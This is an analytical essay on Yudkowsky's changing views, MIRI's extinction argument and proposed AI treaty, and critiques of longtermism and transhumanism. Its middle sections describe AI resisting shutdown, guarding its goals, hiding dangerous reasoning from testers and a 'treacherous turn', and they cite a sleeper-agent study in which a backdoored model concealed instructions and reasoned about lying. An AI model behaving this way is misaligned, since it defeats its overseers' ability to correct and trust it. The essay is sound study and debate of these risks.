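All of this depended on the machine being good, or at least right. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had once been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this "probably true", but no longer knew whether such ethics would seem kind to a human. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), one of a series of posts about his early mistakes, he traced the belief to his own experience. He had used his intelligence to work out his moral code, so he assumed that a far greater intelligence would work out a far better one.

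He had also tried to prove that building a superintelligence must be right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed the argument as he had made it in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
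4. Philosophers have looked for the answer for 2,500 years without success, so it is probably too hard for humans. A superintelligence could find it.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

The argument also seemed to answer the objection that the machine might exterminate humanity. By its logic, anyone who raised this objection was claiming either that extermination was right or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine wasn't wrong either.

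Yudkowsky later thought his mistake had been to assume that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He had also assumed that a reason capable of moving any mind would be the same thing that people mean by "right". But a machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to act on it. Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory in 2008 because he found his old writing too painful to reread, but that writing is consistent with it.

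By 1998 he was no longer sure that people would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky accepted that ethical superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient. He asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 per cent, 90 per cent or anywhere in between.

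### Friendly AI and the turn of 2002

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated friendliness as something that programmers had to design into an AI. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so after improving itself far beyond the human level. He applied Bostrom's term "existential risk" to AI that lacked this friendliness.

He still thought the problem was manageable. He expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also described how, after success, a superintelligence might offer each of the world's six billion people a choice between staying on "Old Earth" and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

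In the book-length paper, Yudkowsky rejected the kind of policy he now supports. He thought Congress would choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and that no court could verify whether a project had made its AI Friendly. He called a worldwide agreement to give up AI "implausible to the point of impossibility". He expected computers to keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who thought they could halt computing should first rid the world of nuclear weapons, as a test case.

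He also warned that panic can lead people to make bad bets. Rather than accept a 20 per cent risk, frightened people might choose a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk. The gamble's overall risk is 85.5 per cent, more than four times the risk they refused.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that his old view collapsed when he understood what he calls an optimisation process. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without foresight. He was also writing a science-fiction story about a physical device that forces a particular outcome without thinking. He asked what the three had in common and concluded that each limits the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

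This made him think of intelligence as an engine, with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a "utility function" that ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same engine would work toward different outcomes. He now saw that his own 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

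*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) places the realisation in late 2002, though Yudkowsky was unsure of the exact order of events. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build the machine. He wrote that he had not understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". In 2001 he had acknowledged the danger on paper without believing in it, like a teenager who knows that people die in car crashes but does not wear a seat belt.

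He had also argued that a careful project must hurry because a careless one might win. He now thought that being the most careful competitor did not make a project safe, since the problem was just as hard however badly everyone else was doing. He concluded that the only safe rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe".

The computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky replied that rival projects did not understand even the basic problems he had already identified, which looked to him like "automatic killers". He added that nobody could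 see what the problem required while focused on the competition.

That is a good reason not to copy the rivals, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about who would finish first. Other groups went on to build the most powerful AI systems. If careful people can't win the race, and a careless winner would kill everyone, the remaining option is to stop the race.

### Why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone

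Yudkowsky's present argument has four steps.

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. For most goals, human beings are an obstacle or a source of materials.
3. The things people care about are complicated, and nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a machine reliably.
4. Developers can't learn from the decisive failure, because nobody will survive it.

The "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Yudkowsky believed the opposite in 1997. On its own, the thesis covers only which machines are possible, not which ones companies will build. The economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts Yudkowsky's conclusion, replied to a numbered version of the argument in a blog post. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of the point was too full of jargon to judge.

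"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long statement of its position, illustrates it with the chess program Stockfish, which does not hate its opponent but never goes easy on anyone and plans around every obstacle. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long and difficult tasks must have the same persistence. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, it will treat a person in the way much as it treats a wall.

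It will also resist being switched off, because it is less likely to reach its goal if it isn't running. And it will protect its goal from change, as Bostrom's paperclip-maker would. Yudkowsky compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

Finally, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, including the atoms people are made of. This reasoning assumes a machine that pursues its goal without limit and does not value human lives for their own sake, so much depends on whether developers can build one that cares about people.

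MIRI divides that problem in two. "Outer alignment" means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. "Inner alignment" means getting any chosen goal into the machine, which MIRI thinks is the more basic difficulty. Engineers train a modern AI by automatically adjusting a huge network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and many different goals can produce good behaviour.

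MIRI's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection selected only for passing on genes, but it did not produce people who want above all to pass on their genes. It gave them tastes that used to go with reproductive success, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food. Those tastes worked well enough until people became clever enough to invent junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which would diverge from it as the machine grows more capable.

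One weakness of the analogy is that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, as MIRI concedes. Developers can also test a system and retrain it if they dislike the results, which evolution could not do. MIRI replies that penalising a system for dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them. It cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model concealed the instructions during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. This is good evidence that a model can conceal a goal from its testers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would give a model such a goal, because the researchers planted this one.

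Developers can correct mistakes only while the machine is too weak to stop them, but MIRI argues that many important problems won't appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous. Testing a weak system is like trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Developers would then have to solve new problems "on the first critical try". Bostrom describes the same problem as the "treacherous turn", but he uses it to urge better preparation, whereas MIRI thinks success within the next decade is extraordinarily unlikely.

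In *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 post listing reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky explained that "lethally difficult" meant he saw no method with even a significant chance of leaving any survivors. He rejected the assumption, which critics sometimes make, that he was asking for a perfect machine.

### The ban

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, a condition the title omits. They do not claim that every possible superintelligence would be deadly.

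They want an international treaty to stop the work. Governments would gather the most powerful computer chips in places that inspectors can monitor. The book suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. The treaty would also make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. Governments would have to back the treaty with force. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

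MIRI has changed along with him. It once aimed to hasten AI, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It now campaigns in public. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which ran into January 2026, a representative said that MIRI had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before, and that more new kinds of project would follow. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, made the case on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where the topics included whether chip tracking, inspections and a US-China agreement could gain time. MIRI revised *The Problem* in December 2025 and still presented it in 2026 as the thorough account of its position. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond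 aggressively and soon.

Yudkowsky's own objections of 2001 apply to this plan, though one of them has become weaker, at least for now. He had expected AI to come within reach of a hacker in a basement, but companies train the leading systems in enormous data centres full of scarce chips, which are far easier for inspectors to find. More efficient methods could still put AI within a hacker's reach, which is why the book proposes restricting research as well as hardware. His worry that a ban would give the advantage to whoever ignored it still stands.

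He now accepts that danger because he thinks going ahead is much worse. His calculation from 2001 shows how much depends on that judgement. The ban he warned against had a 5 per cent chance of working and otherwise left a 90 per cent risk, which makes a total risk of 85.5 per cent. That is far worse than going ahead if going ahead carries a 20 per cent risk, but slightly better if going ahead carries a 90 per cent risk.

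### The hope he kept

Yudkowsky has not given up transhumanism. In his 2007 essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", he started from the ordinary belief that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad. He observed that professional bioethicists seem to apply this rule only up to some critical age and then reverse it, and he asked why it should reverse. He presented transhumanism as the same humane concern applied to people of every age.

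Yudkowsky also asked whether people would enjoy the promised future. In his 2002 essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, he considered whether people who lived for ever would have to alter their own minds to avoid boredom, for instance by making themselves enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs. He thought there were better kinds of fun. In 2008, after he had repudiated his early work, he still wrote that death and old age were the first things that came to mind when he thought of the misfortunes dealt to humans.

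The ban is therefore meant to be temporary. MIRI thinks it is possible in principle to build a superintelligence without the defects it describes, and it would lift the halt once "a scientific consensus exists that we can do so without destroying ourselves". Yudkowsky would prefer to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve the problem. He has long favoured research on this. In December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly share his ideas for it with anyone prepared to spend at least a hundred million dollars a year.

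A permanent ban would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity would never get what mature technology could give it. Yudkowsky wants the same technology, and disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how long people must wait for it and how likely they are to die if they don't wait.

### A case that needs no count of future people

Bostrom's argument rests on the number of possible future lives, while Yudkowsky's rests on the probability of disaster. If there is a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 7.2 billion lives, not counting future people. Even a 1 per cent chance would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives.

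Someone can therefore accept Yudkowsky's priority while rejecting most of Bostrom's moral premises. They need not think it good to create additional happy people, or care about other galaxies. Discounting the future, which greatly weakens Bostrom's case, barely weakens Yudkowsky's. MIRI's scientists would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a death in twenty years still counts for 82 per cent of a death today. Yudkowsky also does not rely on tiny probabilities of vast rewards. He coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a puzzle about such bets, and thinks the danger from AI is nothing like it.

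His case is weaker than Bostrom's in that it depends much more on a high probability of extinction. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end death, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2000. At his old figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 2.7 billion people would then die because of a fifty-year halt. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it removed a risk of extinction of more than about 34 per cent. This calculation is crude, since it treats every death as equally bad and assumes that the halt works. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and cares only about people alive now could reasonably want to go ahead. Bostrom also counts future generations, so on his view a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a long delay.

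### How sure can anyone be?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a June 2022 post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. He later wrote that his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky needed either a fuller defence or removal.

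Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete", and it would be odd to hold a teenager's essays against him for ever. He could add that his worst mistake was to trust the machine too much, but he exaggerated dangers as well as hopes. He thought that the world might have only until about 2010 to get ahead of nanotechnological war, which never came.

A more damaging objection is that the argument could support "very dangerous" without supporting "upward of 90 per cent". If each of the four steps is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 66 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be 90 per cent likely, each step must be more than 97 per cent likely. Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks that people who split up a prediction set each probability too low, because they don't really imagine that the earlier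 steps have come true, and that they overlook other routes to the same result. That is a fair warning about the method, but it is not a reason to put any particular step at 97 per cent.

The claim that there will be no second try is the one most likely to deserve more doubt. When MIRI posted *The Problem* on LessWrong in August 2025, one commenter objected that its confidence depended on AI improving very fast. Developers might instead have several years to work with systems close to the human level, and could find and correct problems before AI was able to take over. The commenter would have been less critical of a weaker conclusion, that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. Yudkowsky has defended the likelihood of very fast improvement at length, notably against Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *The Problem* also argues that early warning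 signs may mislead, because the first systems to deceive their testers will do it badly and observers will conclude that the danger is small.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky gave his most general reply to people who ask how he can be so sure. He compared them to someone who asks how he can be sure they won't win the lottery. We can expect a given ticket to lose without knowing which one will win, and he argued that we can likewise expect an unaligned machine's goals to differ from people's without knowing what those goals would be. The comparison works if the chance of hitting the right goal is anything like the chance of winning the lottery. But developers aim at a goal, look at the results and adjust, rather than drawing goals at random. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much that improves the odds.

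The rule Yudkowsky adopted in 2002, not to step forward until he knew the ground was safe, requires much less certainty of danger, since a one-in-five chance of a landmine is enough to make most people stop walking.

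## The critics: the far future is being used to discount people alive now

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both ask people to put preventing a disaster that may never happen ahead of relieving existing hardships. Their harshest critics think this request does harm regardless of who is right about the disaster. The best known of these critics is the philosopher Émile Torres, who was a longtermist until about 2019 and now calls the view "profoundly dangerous".

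Critics have made four charges that are easy to confuse, though a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest. They argue that the arithmetic makes present suffering look trivial, that the posthuman ideal is a kind of eugenics, that longtermism is transhumanism in disguise, and that a promised paradise could excuse almost anything.

### The arithmetic and the poor

Torres (2021) began *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an article in *Current Affairs*, with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to Bostrom's institute. Tallinn had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it set off runaway warming. Torres attributed this view to Bostrom's figures. Given a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who could live in the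 Virgo Supercluster, a longtermist should choose the second, because that fraction comes to ten billion people.

The example is weaker than it looks, because Torres also believes that we should care equally about people whenever they live. Anyone who believes this should choose the ten billion if they were certain to exist and to benefit as much as the poor would.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a calculation by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They found that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes it very slightly more likely that 10¹⁴ people will one day be born. By their own figures they would have to toss a coin, and Torres hopes that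 readers wouldn't. People may dislike the coin toss because the beneficiaries might never exist, or for the separate reason that the chance of helping them is so small.

Torres cites two of Bostrom's remarks as evidence of the attitude behind the calculations. Bostrom called past catastrophes "mere ripples", and in a later paper he described a collapse of civilisation from which people might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres thinks such language gives people a moral excuse to ignore anything short of extinction.

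Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, replied that Torres had stopped quoting Bostrom one line too early, just before he said that perhaps we should view both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres had also cut the words "for standard utilitarians" from Bostrom's sentence about making existential risk priority number one, two, three and four. Torres pointed out that Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute and was defending her boss. Torres also answered that the criticism was aimed at the view rather than at Bostrom himself, and that "unimaginably bad" plays almost no part in Bostrom's theory, whereas maxipok plays a large one.

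Balwit is right about the quotations. Read in full, neither passage implies that massacres don't matter. But Torres has a point about the theory, because Bostrom put numbers on extinction and described everything else only in words. His best defence is that he never told anyone to live by the numbers alone. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and left room for other moral ends, including help for people alive now. But he also warned against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects", which the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer called "harsh language" when it covered gifts to the global poor.

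Balwit's stronger reply is that longtermists ask where one more dollar would do the most good, not how the world should spend everything it has. By her figures, donors were spending about $200 million a year on longtermist causes, while philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to work on climate change and the world was spending about $60 billion on ice cream. She thought almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on the climate than it does. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks longtermists want to abandon the poor. But it relies on most people not being longtermists, because the calculation gives no reason to stop moving money to longtermist causes until more money no longer lowers the risk.

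The dispute about climate change may be less about morals than it appears. Ozy Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand, and from superintelligent machines at one in ten. Brennan thinks that even one in a thousand would give a longtermist reason to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they believe other dangers are greater. Someone who shared all their moral premises but thought AI harmless could put the climate first.

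That reply doesn't answer Alice Crary, a philosopher who rejects the whole method. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy, Crary (2023) argues roughly as follows. To add up well-being across continents and billions of years, you have to take a view from nowhere in particular, which utilitarians call the point of view of the universe. But to see what is wrong with a racist institution, you need to know its history and who has power over whom, and a total of well-being leaves those things out. The longtermist has therefore excluded part of what makes actions right or wrong before adding anything up, and a larger total doesn't correct the omission.

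Crary applies this to what Ord and MacAskill have written about the climate. They discuss clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the present economic system in place. They also ask whether extreme warming would kill everyone or "only" billions, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Crary thinks a morality that makes this a pressing question is mistaken. She adds that it suits rich donors very well because nobody asks them where their money came from.

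Crary's objection would count against much besides longtermism. She accepts this, and has criticised effective altruists' work on global poverty on the same grounds. She shows that counting who would benefit is not enough, but she does not show that it is worthless. A health ministry that can afford only one of two programmes still has to choose, and it is hard to see how it could choose well without such a count.

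The passage that has angered these critics most comes from the longtermist Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him "substantially more important" to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres thinks this conclusion supports white supremacy, and Crary says it deepens a "racist strain" in longtermist thinking.

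Beckstead was writing about the later effects of saving a life, and held that the lives themselves were worth the same. Balwit points out that Beckstead was also giving thousands of dollars to anti-poverty charities while earning about $20,000 a year as a student. He later added a note to the thesis saying that public health work should generally favour worse-off countries. But as Crary observes, he hasn't disavowed the reasoning, and the reasoning is what should worry a longtermist. If you value saving a life mainly for its effects on the distant future, people can count for less because history has left them poor.

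### The charge of eugenics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that the ideal behind much of the effort to build superhuman AI has its roots in eugenics, a movement that sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. By Torres's account, officials in California alone sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as explaining how building superhuman AI became a dominant goal. "TESCREAL" is Torres and Gebru's acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism.

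Critics link transhumanism to eugenics partly through its history. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, which would use new technology where the first wave used controls on breeding. Critics also argue that both movements prize intelligence, seek to measure and rank it, and let a narrow group decide what a better human being would be. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on this argument, contending that the "humanity" of these utopias does not include Black and other marginalised people.

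Transhumanism's origins prove little by themselves, so critics have to base the charge on what later writers said. Balwit compares transhumanism with medicine, which also has a history of atrocious experiments but which nobody proposes to give up.

In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, a 2023 article for the news site Truthdig, Torres relies heavily on "dysgenic pressures", one of the existential risks Bostrom listed in 2002. Eugenicists used "dysgenic" for whatever they thought made a population worse. Bostrom wrote that in some places people of high intellectual achievement seemed to be having fewer children, and that if this went on long enough, "we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres sees a racial meaning in this, because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups.

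Bostrom didn't mention race in the passage, and he went on to play the danger down. He noted that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first. He borrowed a worry and a word from the eugenicists, but the passage doesn't show that he wanted to decide who has children.

Torres has better evidence in a chapter that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published in 2017. They repeated the claim that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies, and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers compared the test scores of white and non-white Americans, and argued that earlier studies had missed the trend partly because they left out non-white people. Citing a paper doesn't commit anyone to all of it, but two writers who wanted to shed the old associations could have chosen their evidence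 more carefully.

In 2012 somebody asked Yudkowsky how he would design a eugenics programme, and told him to be creative. He recommended starting with "the 3 best modern textbooks on animal breeding", and imagined cash bonuses for parents whose children looked likely to benefit society. Torres cites this answer but admits that it was a fictional exercise, and uses it only to show how comfortable the community is with the subject, which is about as much as it can support.

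In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics, emailed the Extropians' list during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear it. He also wrote that he didn't dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. Torres found the email in 2022 and asked others in the thread whether it was genuine. Bostrom heard about this and published the email himself.

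In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now". He wrote that he had apologised within a day of sending it, and he apologised again without reservation. He said that unequal access to schooling, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise and that he would leave the question to people who knew more.

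Torres infers from that last answer that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996, which is more than Bostrom's words support. Bostrom repudiated the email as a whole but declined to say that its central claim was false. Many readers found this inadequate, understandably, since the claim was offensive even without the slur. Oxford University investigated, and Bostrom has added an extract from its August 2023 finding to his apology: "we do not consider you to be a racist". The investigators also judged the apology sincere.

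The email is relevant to whom we should trust when somebody proposes to make better people, but not to whether extinction would be a terrible loss. Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours giving parents wide choice in selecting or modifying embryos, including for some enhancements. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", a label Torres considers misleading. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned both the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and their assumptions about race and class.

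A couple choosing an embryo is very different from a state sterilising its citizens. The difference is smaller, however, if a society's refusal to enhance itself can count as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent and global refusal can count as one, which gives people who accept the definition a reason to overcome the refusal. This seems to be the most serious form of the charge, and it doesn't depend on anybody's private opinions about race.

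### Transhumanism under another name

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks effective altruists took over the transhumanist programme and gave it a more respectable justification. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and says it disguised the programme in stages.

In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to campaign for technology that was safe and fairly shared. Transhumanists began to describe their aims as a humanitarian cause. In an appeal that year, Yudkowsky's institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" A few years later Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, argued that his research would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving. Such promises still sounded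 like salesmanship, so transhumanists turned to warnings. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", arguing that advocates who admit at the outset that a technology could end the world are harder to attack, and that the technology still ends up at the top of the agenda.

She treats *Astronomical Waste* as central, and unlike Torres she quotes the sentence about priorities with "For standard utilitarians" intact. She finds two aims in the paper that seem to conflict, hurrying towards the technology that would let people settle space and guarding against that same technology. The paper only partly supports her, because Bostrom rejected the case for hurrying, as her own quotation shows. But he did want people to settle space eventually, and the technologies he feared were largely the ones he hoped for.

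Gleiberman argues convincingly that longtermism continues transhumanism. Much of what longtermists discuss, from digital minds to refuges for surviving a catastrophe, was already being discussed by transhumanists twenty years earlier. Her claim that the transhumanism was concealed is less convincing, since Bostrom told the Extropians in 1998 that he wanted to make it an academic discipline, and Yudkowsky has argued for transhumanism under his own name since his teens. Her idea of inoculation is also hard to test, because she can count both praise of a technology and warnings about it as promotion.

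In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) similarly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "AI safety" to cover a transhumanist agenda in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky does hope for a transhumanist future once the danger has passed, but outlawing superintelligence by treaty, as he and Soares propose, would be an unusual way to promote it.

It is harder to say how far these criticisms apply to people who came to longtermism through charity for the poor. Balwit describes transhumanism as "a fringe view within longtermism", and says that Bostrom and Ord object only to keeping humanity as it is for ever, and want later generations to be free to choose. That is a fair reading of the sentences she discusses, but Ord went further elsewhere in *The Precipice*, writing that "rising to our full potential for flourishing would likely involve us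 being transformed". In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield agreed that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, do not face the same challenges.

Brennan's essay contains the best-known reply to the idea of a single bundle. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in it. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, whereas Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths among the sick and hungry. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise assume that AI will shape the future and that human minds are not the only kind worth having. The label helps outsiders notice such assumptions, but it misleads people who use it to infer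 what a particular person believes, as Brennan says Torres constantly does.

Globaia, in its summary of the First Monday paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views. With that caution, the bundle is a fairly plausible claim about a shared history and social environment. It can't show that an effective altruist who worries about pandemics also supports settling the galaxy.

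### What a promised utopia might excuse

Torres asks what actions could be ruled out if the end is paradise. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes posthumans enjoying "the pulsing ecstasy of love", and his estimate of how many such lives there could be is far larger than the death toll of any atrocity.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrated this fear with an example. The CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany. Even on Bostrom's smallest estimate, of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Balwit reports that Häggström resents the way Torres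 has used the example, because Häggström supports longtermism and meant it as a warning to his own side.

Bostrom's 2002 argument for a pre-emptive strike on a country with an uncontrolled doomsday technology gives some support to the charge. But the threat in his example was grave and specific, and many people who have never thought about posthumans would agree with him. His later restriction to methods that break no moral prohibition would rule out the attack on Germany. That restriction isn't part of the calculation, though, so someone who adopts only the calculation won't be bound by it.

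Torres also fears what Yudkowsky's readers might do. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres warned that talk of using force to prevent an AI apocalypse was becoming more common, and cited Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky is plainly calling for force, but his case for the ban is about the deaths of people now alive, not a future utopia. The critics' charge is a much better fit for his 1998 remark about humanity dying to give birth to something greater, though he has since repudiated that way of thinking.

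Brennan adds that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research. Brennan has "no idea" how anyone would enforce one without some threat of military force. This is a strong reply to Torres in particular, but it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky has judged the risks correctly.

Balwit cites as safeguards longtermists' own papers on fanaticism and on acting under moral uncertainty, and says Bostrom was among the first to warn against simply following expected value. She also appeals to longtermists' character, saying that many are vegetarians, many give to charity, and in practice they are "unusually careful not to cause harm". Crary is unconvinced and finds "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a dictator.

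The argument from character has looked weaker since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had committed large sums to longtermist organisations, and he turned out to have run an enormous fraud. Brennan notes that other effective altruists universally condemned it, but a movement can't rely on the good character of everyone who joins. Nobody has shown that calculations about future people led him to commit the fraud, and Crary herself treats it as a side issue.

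Brennan is franker than Balwit about the underlying difficulty. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they follow an argument until its conclusions become monstrous and then stop. They have an excellent reason to stop, because human reasoning is unreliable and anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake. But Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to decide where to stop, and that everyone would rather change the subject.

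### Critics who disagree about the danger

More recent critics have attacked the predictions as well as the morals. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the futures technology billionaires promise, such as cities on Mars and minds copied into computers, are mostly fantasy, and that fear of a superintelligent machine is no better founded. If he is right about space and copied minds, Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives no longer hold, but this would not affect the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives that could be lived on Earth.

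James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who gains from the fear. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power". He argues that the loudest warnings come from people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk who are building the systems, and that warning of a hypothetical catastrophe lets them present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians. The public, he says, hears less about warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm, or Palestinians whose neighbourhoods are targeted by automated weapons. He cites the British government, which set up a body to study extreme future risks while its labour protections fell behind.

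O'Sullivan describes Altman's and Musk's position well, but his description doesn't fit Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Neither runs a company that builds AI, and Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would outlaw those companies' main business. O'Sullivan's essay also assumes that attention to future dangers takes attention away from present ones. That may be true for a regulator with a small staff, but a rule requiring companies to test and disclose what their systems do could address both kinds of danger.

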